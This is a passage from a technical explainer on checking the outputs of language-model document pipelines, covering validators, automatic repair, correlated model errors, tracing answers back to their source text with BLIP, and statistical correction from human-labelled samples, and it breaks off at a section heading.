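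| Relevance | The extracted repair history is about the valve and not the pump | A model |

Most of the uses are domain checks, according to Lee, Chan and colleagues. These checks cost almost nothing and give the same result every time, but they can't catch a wrong answer in the right format. If the model returns the date of an inspection instead of the date of the incident, the check passes because the field contains a valid date.

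*PromptPort* (2026) tests extraction with small open models such as Gemma 9B and Mistral 7B, and reports that converting their output to one standard format recovered 6 to 8 points of F1 lost to format errors. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) used a language model to extract details from research papers. Code checked that each value had the right type and reran the extraction up to twice if a check failed. The researchers also required accuracy above 75% against human labels on 125 papers before reporting model results for a question.

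The system also needs an instruction for answers that keep failing. In the design by Lee, Chan and colleagues, the user sets the number of retries and chooses whether to keep the answer, drop the row or stop the whole query if they all fail. In a count of stuck valves, keeping the answer may leave an error in the total, and dropping the row has the same effect as answering "no". Stopping is the only choice that can't produce a wrong total, but the query would then return no result if a single report out of 100,000 kept failing.

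### A validation loop in DocETL

DocETL offers both kinds of check. A user can write a rule in Python, and if an output breaks the rule, the system tries again and tells the model what went wrong. For mistakes that are hard to express as a rule, DocETL has a loop called gleaning. Shankar and colleagues illustrate it with a transcript that mentions two police officers:

1. The model reads the transcript and extracts information about Officer X, but leaves out Officer Y.
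2. A validator, which is a separate model call, receives the original prompt, the output and a question written for this task, such as whether any instance of misconduct is missing. It replies that Officer Y is missing.
3. The first model receives its earlier prompt and reply together with this feedback, and returns a new list with both officers.
4. The loop ends when the validator finds nothing to improve or when it reaches a set number of rounds, which is one in this example.

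Gleaning takes three calls instead of one. Shankar and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini, which had to pick 10 positive and 10 negative reviews of a video game from a set of 300 and list them by date. In the original pipeline, 46.5% of the review IDs the model returned did not exist, compared with 31.2% in the improved pipeline, which used gleaning. But the improved pipeline also split the reviews into chunks and used separate prompts for positive and negative ones, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from gleaning.

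Ordinary code could have removed all the remaining invented IDs by looking up each one in the source. The model validator was more useful for feedback on the order of the reviews, which it repeatedly found to be wrong, although code could have sorted them too.

Gleaning makes the most sense for long documents with many items, where a first pass is likely to miss some. It is riskier when the model is looking for something rare. The earlier filter, with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, answers "no" to 97,070 of the 100,000 incident reports, and only 50 of those answers are wrong. Suppose the system asks the model again about all 97,070 reports. If the second pass corrects half of the 50 wrong answers but also changes 0.5% of the right ones to "yes", it finds 25 more stuck valves and adds about 485 false alarms.

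### How many flags are right

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong, and a validator flags 60% of the wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
| Accepted | 2,000 | 90,250 | 92,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only 39% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 2,000 errors remain among the accepted ones. The validator has still been useful, since the error rate among accepted answers is 2.2% instead of 5%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, gives the general formula. If *a* is the accuracy of the original answers, *t* the share of right answers that the validator accepts and *u* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

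> share of accepted answers that are right = *at* / [*at* + (1 − *a*)*u*]

Here that is 0.95 × 0.95 / (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 97.8%.

If only 1,000 of the answers were wrong, the same validator would flag 600 of them along with 4,950 right answers, so 11% of its flags would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, concludes that model-based checking is worthwhile only where errors are common or people review the flags. It also puts the cost of a model check at about a hundred times that of a rule-based one.

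It therefore helps to check the answers that are most likely to be wrong. For the stuck valves, these are the 2,930 yeses, of which 1,980 are false alarms. If the validator rejects 60% of the false alarms and 5% of the true matches, the count falls to about 1,695. That is still far above the true count of 1,000, but the check adds only 3% more calls. Checking the noes as well would wrongly flag about 4,850 correct answers to find 30 missed reports.

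These examples use a single catch rate for all errors, but real validators catch some kinds more often than others. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tests two checks on errors that models made when turning word problems into equations. One check caught 95% of the errors in variables but only 79% of those in constraints. The other caught 83% and 67%, respectively.

### When automatic repair makes things worse

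A system may send flagged answers to people or have a model repair them. Automatic repair fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. With 3,000 wrong and 4,750 right answers among the flags, it reduces the number of errors only if

> 3,000 × share of wrong answers fixed > 4,750 × share of right answers spoiled

A repair step that fixes every wrong answer can spoil up to 63% of the right ones before it adds more errors than it removes. If it fixes only half of the wrong answers, the limit is 32%. The table shows how many errors would remain after three kinds of repair, using the same validator.

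| Repair of flagged answers | Errors left, starting from 5,000 | Errors left, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes 70% of wrong answers, spoils 10% of right ones | 3,375 | 1,075 |
| Fixes 50%, spoils 50% | 5,875 | 3,175 |
| Always switches yes to no and no to yes | 6,750 | 5,350 |

The first kind of repair helps when 5% of answers are wrong but does slight harm when 1% are. An analyst who improves the original prompt may therefore need to switch off a repair step that used to help.

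*What to Format and How* (2026) compares two triggers for a retry in document formatting. Retrying only when a software command had failed gave modest gains for Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.6, and none for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Having the model judge its own output made no difference or slightly lowered the scores, because the model found faults in correct text and changed it. A failed command is almost certainly a real error, so retrying after one is unlikely to damage correct text.

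More rounds of checking do not necessarily help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly verified their own solutions to reasoning problems, the specificity of the checks fell with each round. Larger models did not consistently do better. The problems that reached later rounds were also harder, which may account for some of the decline.

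### Tests of self-verification

Early results were discouraging. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues blamed the failure on error detection, since a model can't correct a mistake it doesn't detect. Newer tests have had more mixed results.

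In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested verification on a labelling task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Claude 3 Sonnet sorted what tutors wrote in 30 online maths sessions into 11 categories, such as giving a hint or correcting an error. The same model or a different one then compared each label with the category definitions and either kept or changed it.

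| Method | Average kappa with the answer key |
|---|---|
| One pass | 0.32 |
| Same model checks | 0.64 |
| Different model checks | 0.44 |

Self-verification doubled agreement beyond chance. The gains were largest for categories that depend on the tutor's intention, such as prompting a student to take the next step. The models already recognised praise well, so there was little room for improvement. Checks by a different model helped in some pairings and made results worse in others.

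The size of the gain is doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that all three models averaged above 0.60 after self-verification, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT-5 at 0.73. But for the three to average 0.64, Claude would have to be at about 0.42, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The answer key also raises doubt about whether the gain required verification. To create the key, one researcher and Gemini each labelled all 1,881 messages, and a second person chose between their labels on the 501 where they disagreed. That person sided with Gemini 53% of the time, so Gemini's labels matched about 88% of the final key without any verification. Yet in the experiment, Gemini's first pass was about as poor as those of the other models. The average kappa gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, which could explain part of this gap. The first pass may also have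 been unusually weak, in which case a better prompt might have achieved much of the same gain in one pass.

Verification also needs a second call for each label. Ahtisham and colleagues did not test how well a stronger model or a vote over several independent passes would have done for the same money. In the DocETL test with game reviews, the improved pipeline cost 5.3 times as much as a single pass over all the data would have. Shankar and colleagues point out that this is less than the tenfold price difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but they also did not report how well GPT-4o would have done in a single pass.

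Song compares equal numbers of calls, though on a different kind of task. The test used 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Claude reviewed them either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as outside reviewers.

Claude was only slightly better at finding the planted errors in a new conversation (F1 of 28.6%) than in the original one (27.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models. Gemini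 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Claude.

About three quarters of the problems that Claude reported in new conversations matched no planted error. Some may still have been real errors, but if most were false, a system that acted on every finding would make many unnecessary changes. Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and it matched reported problems to planted errors using keywords and locations, so these rates are rough.

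### Mistakes that models share

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each answer 95% of 100,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the system flags every answer on which they disagree.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected if errors are independent | 4,750 | 4,750 | 250 |
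| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |

The models are equally accurate in every row, even though they agree on 99% of the answers in the last one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

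Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while sharing a company was associated with 2.2 points more. They also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

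Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since test writers often include a tempting wrong option that two quite different models could both choose. The figures also don't carry over directly to a yes-or-no filter, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for a filter is how often both models are wrong on the same document.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

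> CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For the two models above, it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. If they share half their errors, they agree on 95% of the answers and CAPA is 0.47. If they share 90% of their errors, CAPA is 0.89. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final answers.

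The researchers then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

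Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues warn that this could weaken AI oversight as people come to rely on it more. They also note that they have not shown that similarity causes the judges to give higher scores. The judges were open models from 2024, and none of the tests involved filtering or extracting information from long documents.

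Song, who cites Kim and colleagues, found that using different models for two reviews reduced the overlap between their findings, but much of it remained. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their combined findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%.

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in DocETL, where one model may both rewrite a pipeline and judge the result. They let users choose a different model for each job. In a test on legal contracts, GPT-4o-mini ranked 30 versions of a pipeline, and its ranking correlated with the ranking by F1 (Kendall's tau of 0.64). Ignoring ties, about 82% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

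### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Checking works best when it is easier than the original task, as when a program is hard to write but easy to test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a model choose among several attempts at the same problem. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the share of solved problems from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software bugs, and from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Part of the gain comes from making more attempts.

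*PromptPort* applies a similar idea to extraction. A trained verifier chooses among the values that several small models extract for each field. This added 14 to 16 points of F1 beyond the gain from fixing formats and brought the score to 0.890. A perfect choice among the available values would have scored 0.896. When trained without the outputs of two of the six models and tested on all six, the verifier still scored 0.874 to 0.884, so it had evidently learned to identify reliable values, not just patterns specific to particular models. However, the method requires running several models on every document, and it can't supply a value that none of them found.

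In a document pipeline, extracted information is often easier to check than to find. Finding a contract's value in 300 pages is hard, but checking a proposed figure against the paragraph it came from is much easier. Some checks need only code, which can test whether the items on an invoice add up to its stated total, or whether an incident is dated before its repair.

Checking the answer of a yes-or-no filter is no easier than producing it. To check a "yes" to whether a report describes a stuck valve, a second call has to read the same report and answer the same question, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate than the first. The check becomes easier if the filter must also return the sentence that describes the fault.

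## Tracing answers back to their source text

If the filter returned a sentence from the report with each "yes", a reviewer could check one report quickly. Checking a count is harder, because no document contains the statement "57 stuck valves at Plant 7". The reviewer has to find the reports that were counted, and then the words in each one that led the model to its answer.

Provenance is the part of the source text that an answer came from. Lineage is the record of the inputs, steps, prompts and model versions that produced the answer. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey about the data behind language models, similarly distinguishes the origin of data from its transformation over time, and notes that people often confuse the two terms.

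### From a count to a sentence

In the earlier example of a filter followed by an extraction step, the system counted 57 stuck valves at Plant 7 instead of 40. A reviewer could trace that figure like this:

| Step | What the reviewer looks up | What the system must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The 57 reports counted under "Plant 7" | Report numbers in every group, and the grouping rule |
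| Extracted field | The site the model gave for each report | The raw reply, the cleaned value and any merging of names |
| Accepted reports | The filter's "yes" for each report | Every reply, including each "no", failed call and retry |
| Sentence | The words behind the "yes" and behind the site | The exact text sent to the model, and where the evidence stands in the original file |
| Prompt and model | The instruction that produced each reply | The full prompt, model version, settings and time of the call |

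For 19 of the 57 reports, the system took the site from a sentence about a repair shop at Plant 7, but the incident happened at Plant 4. The reviewer can remove those reports, leaving 38. Tracing Plant 4's count of 361 would reveal no mistakes, although the true number is 400. By tracing a figure back to its sources, a reviewer can find reports that don't belong in it, but not reports that the system left out.

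The stored record has to describe the steps that ran, which may differ from the steps the user wrote. Wei and colleagues explain that in DocETL, a user gives each operator a type, a prompt template, an output format and a model. The optimizer may then switch the model, replace a model call with generated code, or split and merge operators.

Systems also need to save sources with their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines released chat records, including some from Perplexity, a search service that answers with a language model. For 39.8% of the Perplexity replies with citation-like wording, the records contained no link or other source. Users may have seen the sources at the time, but nobody can recover them from those records.

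### What databases can trace

Database researchers have long studied how to trace a result to its inputs. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, describe three kinds of provenance from this research. Why-provenance identifies the input rows that produced a result, where-provenance the exact cells its values came from, and how-provenance the operations that combined the inputs.

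A database can store the links between results and their source data as it runs, or work them out later. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) cites Titian and Smoke as systems that capture the links during the computation, and GProM as one that rewrites the query to recover them on demand. Recomputing suits ordinary code, which normally gives the same result again. But repeating a language-model call costs money and may produce a different reply, so a document pipeline should store its links and replies during the run.

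Pipelines often pass data through several software libraries, each of which represents the data differently. Zhao (2025), in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations*, notes that a list of the datasets used is too coarse for many purposes, while tracking every variable takes a lot of time and storage. Zhao proposes XProv, which would label common operations with the kinds of links they can create, such as "each output row depends only on one input row". XProv is a design, so there are no results yet on how well it works.

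Zhao also separates direct from indirect influence. Suppose code deletes every row with a blank cell from a table of people's ages and numbers of children. A "2" left in the children column comes directly from the same cell in the original table. The person's age influences it indirectly, because a blank age would have removed the whole row. In the valve pipeline, the filter's "yes" also influences the site indirectly, so a reviewer who traces only the site will miss a false alarm.

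These methods work because the rules of each operation are known or can be inferred from its behaviour. With a model call, the system records which report went in and which reply came out, but not which sentences in the report affected the reply.

### Sentences that models cite for their own answers

The cheapest way to find those sentences is to ask the model. Lin and colleagues tested this on scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical texts, using five collections of 500 question-document pairs each. They gave the model a question, its answer and the document with numbered sentences, and it returned the numbers of the sentences that contributed to the answer. They then asked the question again, giving the model only those sentences. They also tried retrieval, which picks the text with the most similar embeddings.

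| Evidence | Answers reproduced, average | Range across the five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences cited by GPT-4o | 74% | 65% to 79% |
| Sentences cited by GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 59% to 71% |
| Sentences cited by Gemini 2 Flash | 53% | 37% to 68% |
| Retrieval of 10% of the text | 63% | 49% to 78% |
| Retrieval of 5% of the text | 37% | 24% to 46% |
| Retrieval of 1% of the text | 16% | 9% to 23% |

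All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A citation that fails this test can still be useful. For example, a model may cite the sentence that gives a company's number of employees but omit the earlier one that names the company. The model cannot answer from the cited sentence alone, but a person who knows which company the report is about can.

A cited passage can also support an answer without being its source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the source to produce it. A model can produce an answer it learned in training and then cite any passage that supports it.

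In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be led to cite a different passage. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answer questions from five numbered passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

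The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but they measured how often planted words can attract a citation, so their conclusion goes beyond their data. Still, incident reports repeat a lot of standard wording, so a model could easily cite a passage that merely resembles its answer.

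*OmniTrace* (2026) tests citations by hiding the cited material. On documents, hiding the parts chosen by the paper's own tracing method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of parts cited by Qwen2.5-Omni. Asking for citations can also change the answer. In the video test, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when the prompt required them. A pipeline can avoid this by asking for the evidence in a separate call, after it has stored the answer.

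### How BLIP searches for evidence

Lin and colleagues built BLIP, which tests evidence before showing it. They call a subset of a text "verifiable provenance" if the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question when given only that subset. The subset is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

Take this short incident report, with the question "What is the tag of the valve that stuck?" and the answer "V-12":

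1. The night shift began start-up at 05:10.
2. Pressure was normal on both lines.
3. The inlet valves on lines 1 and 2 carry the tags V-11 and V-12.
4. Mechanics serviced both in March.
5. At 05:40 the inlet valve on line 2 would not open.
6. The operator stopped the pump.
7. Nobody was hurt.
8. Normal running resumed at 07:00.

Eight sentences have 256 possible subsets, so trying them all would take too many model calls even for a text this short. BLIP first prunes the text by splitting it into blocks of, say, two sentences and ranking the blocks by similarity to the question and answer. Suppose sentences 3–4 rank first and 5–6 second. With only 3–4, the model cannot identify which valve stuck. With 3–6 it answers "V-12", so BLIP discards the other four sentences.

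BLIP then refines what remains by trying to remove one sentence at a time, starting from the end. It removes sentence 6 because the answer is still "V-12" without it, but keeps sentence 5 because the model can't identify the valve without it. It then removes sentence 4 and keeps sentence 3. A second pass finds that neither 5 nor 3 can be removed, so the search ends with those two sentences as the evidence.

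This search takes eight calls, which process 16 sentences in total, twice the length of the report. For long documents, the total is smaller relative to the document's length because pruning removes most of the text early. BLIP normally uses 20 blocks. If about eight of them are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranked blocks. When many sentences remain after pruning, it tries deleting one, then two, then four at a time, and returns to one after a failure. Working from the end also keeps the beginning of each prompt unchanged, and providers charge less for text that a model has just processed.

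A minimal set is not always the smallest possible. Suppose sentence 1 alone gives the answer, and so do sentences 1, 2 and 3 together, but no pair does. If BLIP reaches the set of three, it stops there. Lin and colleagues claim that this can't happen when every sufficient subset can grow to the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer. This condition held in 97% to 99% of their cases, depending on the model. Their proof has a gap, because that growth may skip the set where BLIP stopped. In a four-sentence text, suppose that only these combinations give the answer: 1, 1+4, 1+2+4, 1+2+3 and the full text. The condition holds, yet BLIP can still return 1+2+3, though the only harm is that a reviewer reads two unnecessary sentences.

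### Size and cost of the evidence

These results are for the recommended version of BLIP with GPT-4o-mini. The cost is that of finding the evidence, as a multiple of the cost of answering the question.

| Collection | Average document, tokens | Evidence, share of the text | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 s |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 s |
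| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| CUAD (contracts) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 s |
| PubMedQA (medical texts) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 s |

BLIP's evidence always reproduced the answer because the method only accepts text that does. The more informative results are that the evidence is short and the search is affordable. By comparison, removing single sentences from the full text without pruning took over two hours on Qasper and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question.

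At these ratios, finding evidence for all 100,000 incident reports would cost $220 to $280 on top of the $200 filter, while finding it for only the 2,930 accepted reports would add about $7.

The researchers also used two collections of tables in which the rows needed for each answer were known. BLIP's evidence always included all of those rows, and it contained no others for 96% to 100% of the questions. Models asked to cite their sources picked exactly the right rows 58% to 83% of the time.

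### What a reviewer of police records gains

Lin and colleagues developed BLIP while working on the Police Records Access Project, which collects files on misconduct and use of force by police in California. They report that the collection has over 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. Stanford's *New database makes once-secret police records accessible to the public* (2025) gives the same page count but reports about 12,000 cases and 3,500 requests to agencies, so Lin and colleagues may have confused the number of requests with the number of cases.

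In one example, journalists want the names of officers who used force, and the model finds a name in a 35-page document. Without evidence, a journalist may have to read all 35 pages to check the name. An engineer on the project wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain", which cut review time to a seventh but missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones. If BLIP's evidence were 3% to 11% of the document, as in the other collections, the journalist would read one to four pages. Across 1.5 million pages, even 3% is 45,000 pages for a single question, so people would still have to choose which answers to check.

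Eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence for four documents at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages found by retrieval. Without evidence, they typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. BLIP's lowest rating, 4.1, was for a police report. One piece of evidence listed a reporting officer as the "involved officer" under the heading "Use of force details", which left it unclear whether he had used force. The study did not measure whether people with BLIP's evidence caught more wrong answers.

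The project also needs more than one model call per fact. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that worked on the database, describes the process in *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database*. Models extracted key facts that the team used to group documents into cases, under continuous human supervision. Models then extracted further details about each case. A case can therefore have the wrong date because a model misread a page or because the page belongs to another case. BLIP can find the sentence the date came from, but not why the page was placed in that case.

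The same problem affects officers' names. Shankar and colleagues ran DocETL on 227 of the project's documents and got very poor summaries until they added a step to match the names. The project's team groups names with its own algorithm and has people check the groups. Lin and colleagues leave extending BLIP to chains of steps for future work.

### Evidence that reproduces a wrong answer

Suppose a report states, "The inlet valve stuck at 05:40. Inspection found the valve sound and the gauge faulty." The filter wrongly answers "yes". The model still answers "yes" without the second sentence, so BLIP removes it and shows the reviewer only the first. The remaining sentence passes BLIP's test and looks convincing, but the deleted one would have exposed the mistake. A reviewer should therefore see the surrounding text as well, at least when the answer matters.

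A right answer can also come with irrelevant evidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a paper's publication year, which BLIP might find in an unrelated entry in the reference list. BLIP can look for several separate sets of evidence so that a person can choose among them. Looking for up to five sets raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

For some questions, a minimal set is of little use even when the answer is right. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and 3 alone has the same average, but a reviewer needs all five numbers. If code calculates the average, the stored lineage will list all five numbers.

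BLIP also has to check whether two answers are equivalent, such as "2012" and "year 2012". A model can judge this, and in a test on 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences, five models were correct about 94% of the time. If the judge wrongly accepts a different answer, BLIP may delete a sentence that mattered and still report success. The stuck-valve filter avoids this problem because code can compare one "yes" with another. But BLIP still requires the original model, so nobody can repeat its test once the provider withdraws that version.

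### Answers with no sentence to show

Evidence is most useful for checking a "yes". If reviewers used it to remove all 1,980 false alarms from the stuck-valve count, the total would fall from 2,930 to 950, close to the true 1,000. Evidence is less useful for finding the 50 missed reports, because they are among the 97,070 that the filter rejected, and most rejected reports contain no sentence that explains the "no".

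A few rejected reports may state that every valve worked, and a reviewer can check that statement. But if a report never mentions a valve, the model will probably answer "no" when given any part of the report, or an empty page. BLIP could then delete every sentence without changing the answer, which would leave the reviewer no text to check.

A "not mentioned" answer depends on the whole text, and on that text being complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official list of all titles, the answer is "no". If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete list of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

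Min and colleagues tested models from three families on such cases. The models often treated partial evidence as complete when the text only implied that something was missing. Prompt changes that reduced unjustified "no" answers tended to increase needless "unknown" answers, and vice versa. Saeed and Razniewski met a similar problem when a model checked claims against sources. Their prompt includes a strict rule, with three examples, that a source does not refute a claim by failing to mention it, because a model without that rule confuses omission with refutation.

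For each "no", a pipeline can at least store how much of the document the model received and which pages failed to scan. The contract tool that ProPublica examined read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, so its "no" answers could not account for any text after that point. The pipeline should also record "not mentioned in the complete report" and "report incomplete" as separate answers, since code would otherwise count both as "no".

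The collection can be incomplete, and tracing answers back to their source text can't reveal missing records. HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) describes how the police project compared its cases with California's databases on use of force, deaths in custody and complaints. If an incident appears in those databases but not in the files, an agency may not have released the records. When the files are complete but the model overlooked something, people have to read some of the rejected documents to find the omission.

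## Human checks on a sample and statistical correction

Reading all 97,070 rejected reports would defeat the purpose of using a model. People can instead check a random sample of the model's answers, estimate how often it is wrong, and use that estimate to correct the count.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an engineer checks a random sample of 300 of the 100,000 answers and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. About 1,000 answers could still be wrong, which is as many as there are stuck valves.

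| Random checks, all correct | Error rate is below about | Errors still possible in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. It barely depends on the size of the collection, so with the same 300 checks, a million answers could still contain up to about 10,000 errors. The limit holds only for a random sample, which the first 300 reports in a file may not be, because they may all come from one plant.

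The filter with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 gives 2,030 wrong answers. Checking 300 of its answers would turn up about six errors, which is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. An engineer might accept that, although the filter's count is almost three times too high.

### Checking accepted and rejected reports separately

The problem is much easier to see if the engineer samples by the filter's answer. In a sample of 300 from the 2,930 reports that the filter accepted, about 203 would be wrongly accepted. Precision would therefore be between about 27% and 38%, meaning that only about 800 to 1,100 of the accepted reports describe a stuck valve.

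The 50 missed faults are much harder to find. A sample of 300 from the 97,070 rejected reports would contain none of them about 86% of the time. Finding none would show only that fewer than 1% of the rejected reports were rejected by mistake, so there could still be up to about 970 missed faults, and the filter's recall could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 100%. People would have to read about 5,600 rejected reports to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed fault.

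*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used a model to scan AI agent transcripts for violations. The researchers planned to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's recall had wide intervals.

For rare behaviour, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends running a broader search first and reviewing what it finds. The engineers could ask the model whether each report mentions any valve trouble. Suppose this picks out 5,000 of the rejected reports, including 40 of the 50 missed faults. A sample of 300 from that group would have a 92% chance of containing at least one missed fault. The engineers would still need to check some of the other 92,070 reports, because the broader search can miss faults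 too.

A sample that deliberately overrepresents some answers also gives a misleading accuracy figure unless the analyst reweights the results. If the engineer pools 300 accepted and 300 rejected reports, the filter is right on about 397 of the 600, or 66%, although it is right on 98% of the whole collection. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of risk factors in chatbot conversations, reports that a model agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. The researchers chose the texts to include enough rare cases, and caution that the figure does not measure accuracy in the population.

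### Prediction-powered inference

People can also use the labelled sample to correct the count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few human labels with a model's answers for every document:

> estimated share = model's average over all documents + average of (human label − model label) over a random sample

A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. The filter's average over all the reports is 2.93%. The human's answer minus the filter's is −1 for a false alarm and +1 for a missed fault. A random sample of 1,000 reports contains, on average, 19.8 false alarms and 0.5 missed faults, so the average difference is (−19.8 + 0.5)/1,000, or −1.93%. Adding this to 2.93% gives 1%, or 1,000 stuck valves, which is the correct number.

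The formula holds however biased the model is. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity, but the labelled sample must come from the collection being counted. The analyst must also finalize the prompt before using these labels. If the engineers kept rewriting the prompt until the filter got all 1,000 sampled reports right, the correction would be zero, even if the filter still made mistakes on the other 99,000. They need a separate set of labelled reports to improve the prompt.

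Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". Its weakness is that a single sample can land far from the truth. For a random sample of *n* labels from *N* documents, the 95% margin of error in the count is approximately

> margin = 1.96 × *N* × √(*V*/*n*)

If the engineers use only the human labels, *V* is the variance of those labels, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 617 on a true count of 1,000. For prediction-powered inference, *V* is the variance of the differences, 0.0199 here. The margin is then 875, so the engineers would get a more precise count without the model's 100,000 answers.

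The human-only estimate varies with the number of stuck valves in the sample, about 10. The corrected estimate varies with the number of mistakes the model makes in the sample, about 20. For a rare condition, prediction-powered inference is therefore more precise than human labels alone only if the model makes fewer mistakes than there are true matches. It does much better with a more specific filter or a more common condition. The last column uses a refinement described below.

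| True matches | Specificity | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, prediction-powered | Margin, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 617 | 875 | 516 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 617 | 239 | 232 |
| 30,000 | 0.98 | 2,840 | 1,055 | 1,038 |

Every row assumes 1,000 human labels and a recall of 0.95.

### Giving the model less weight

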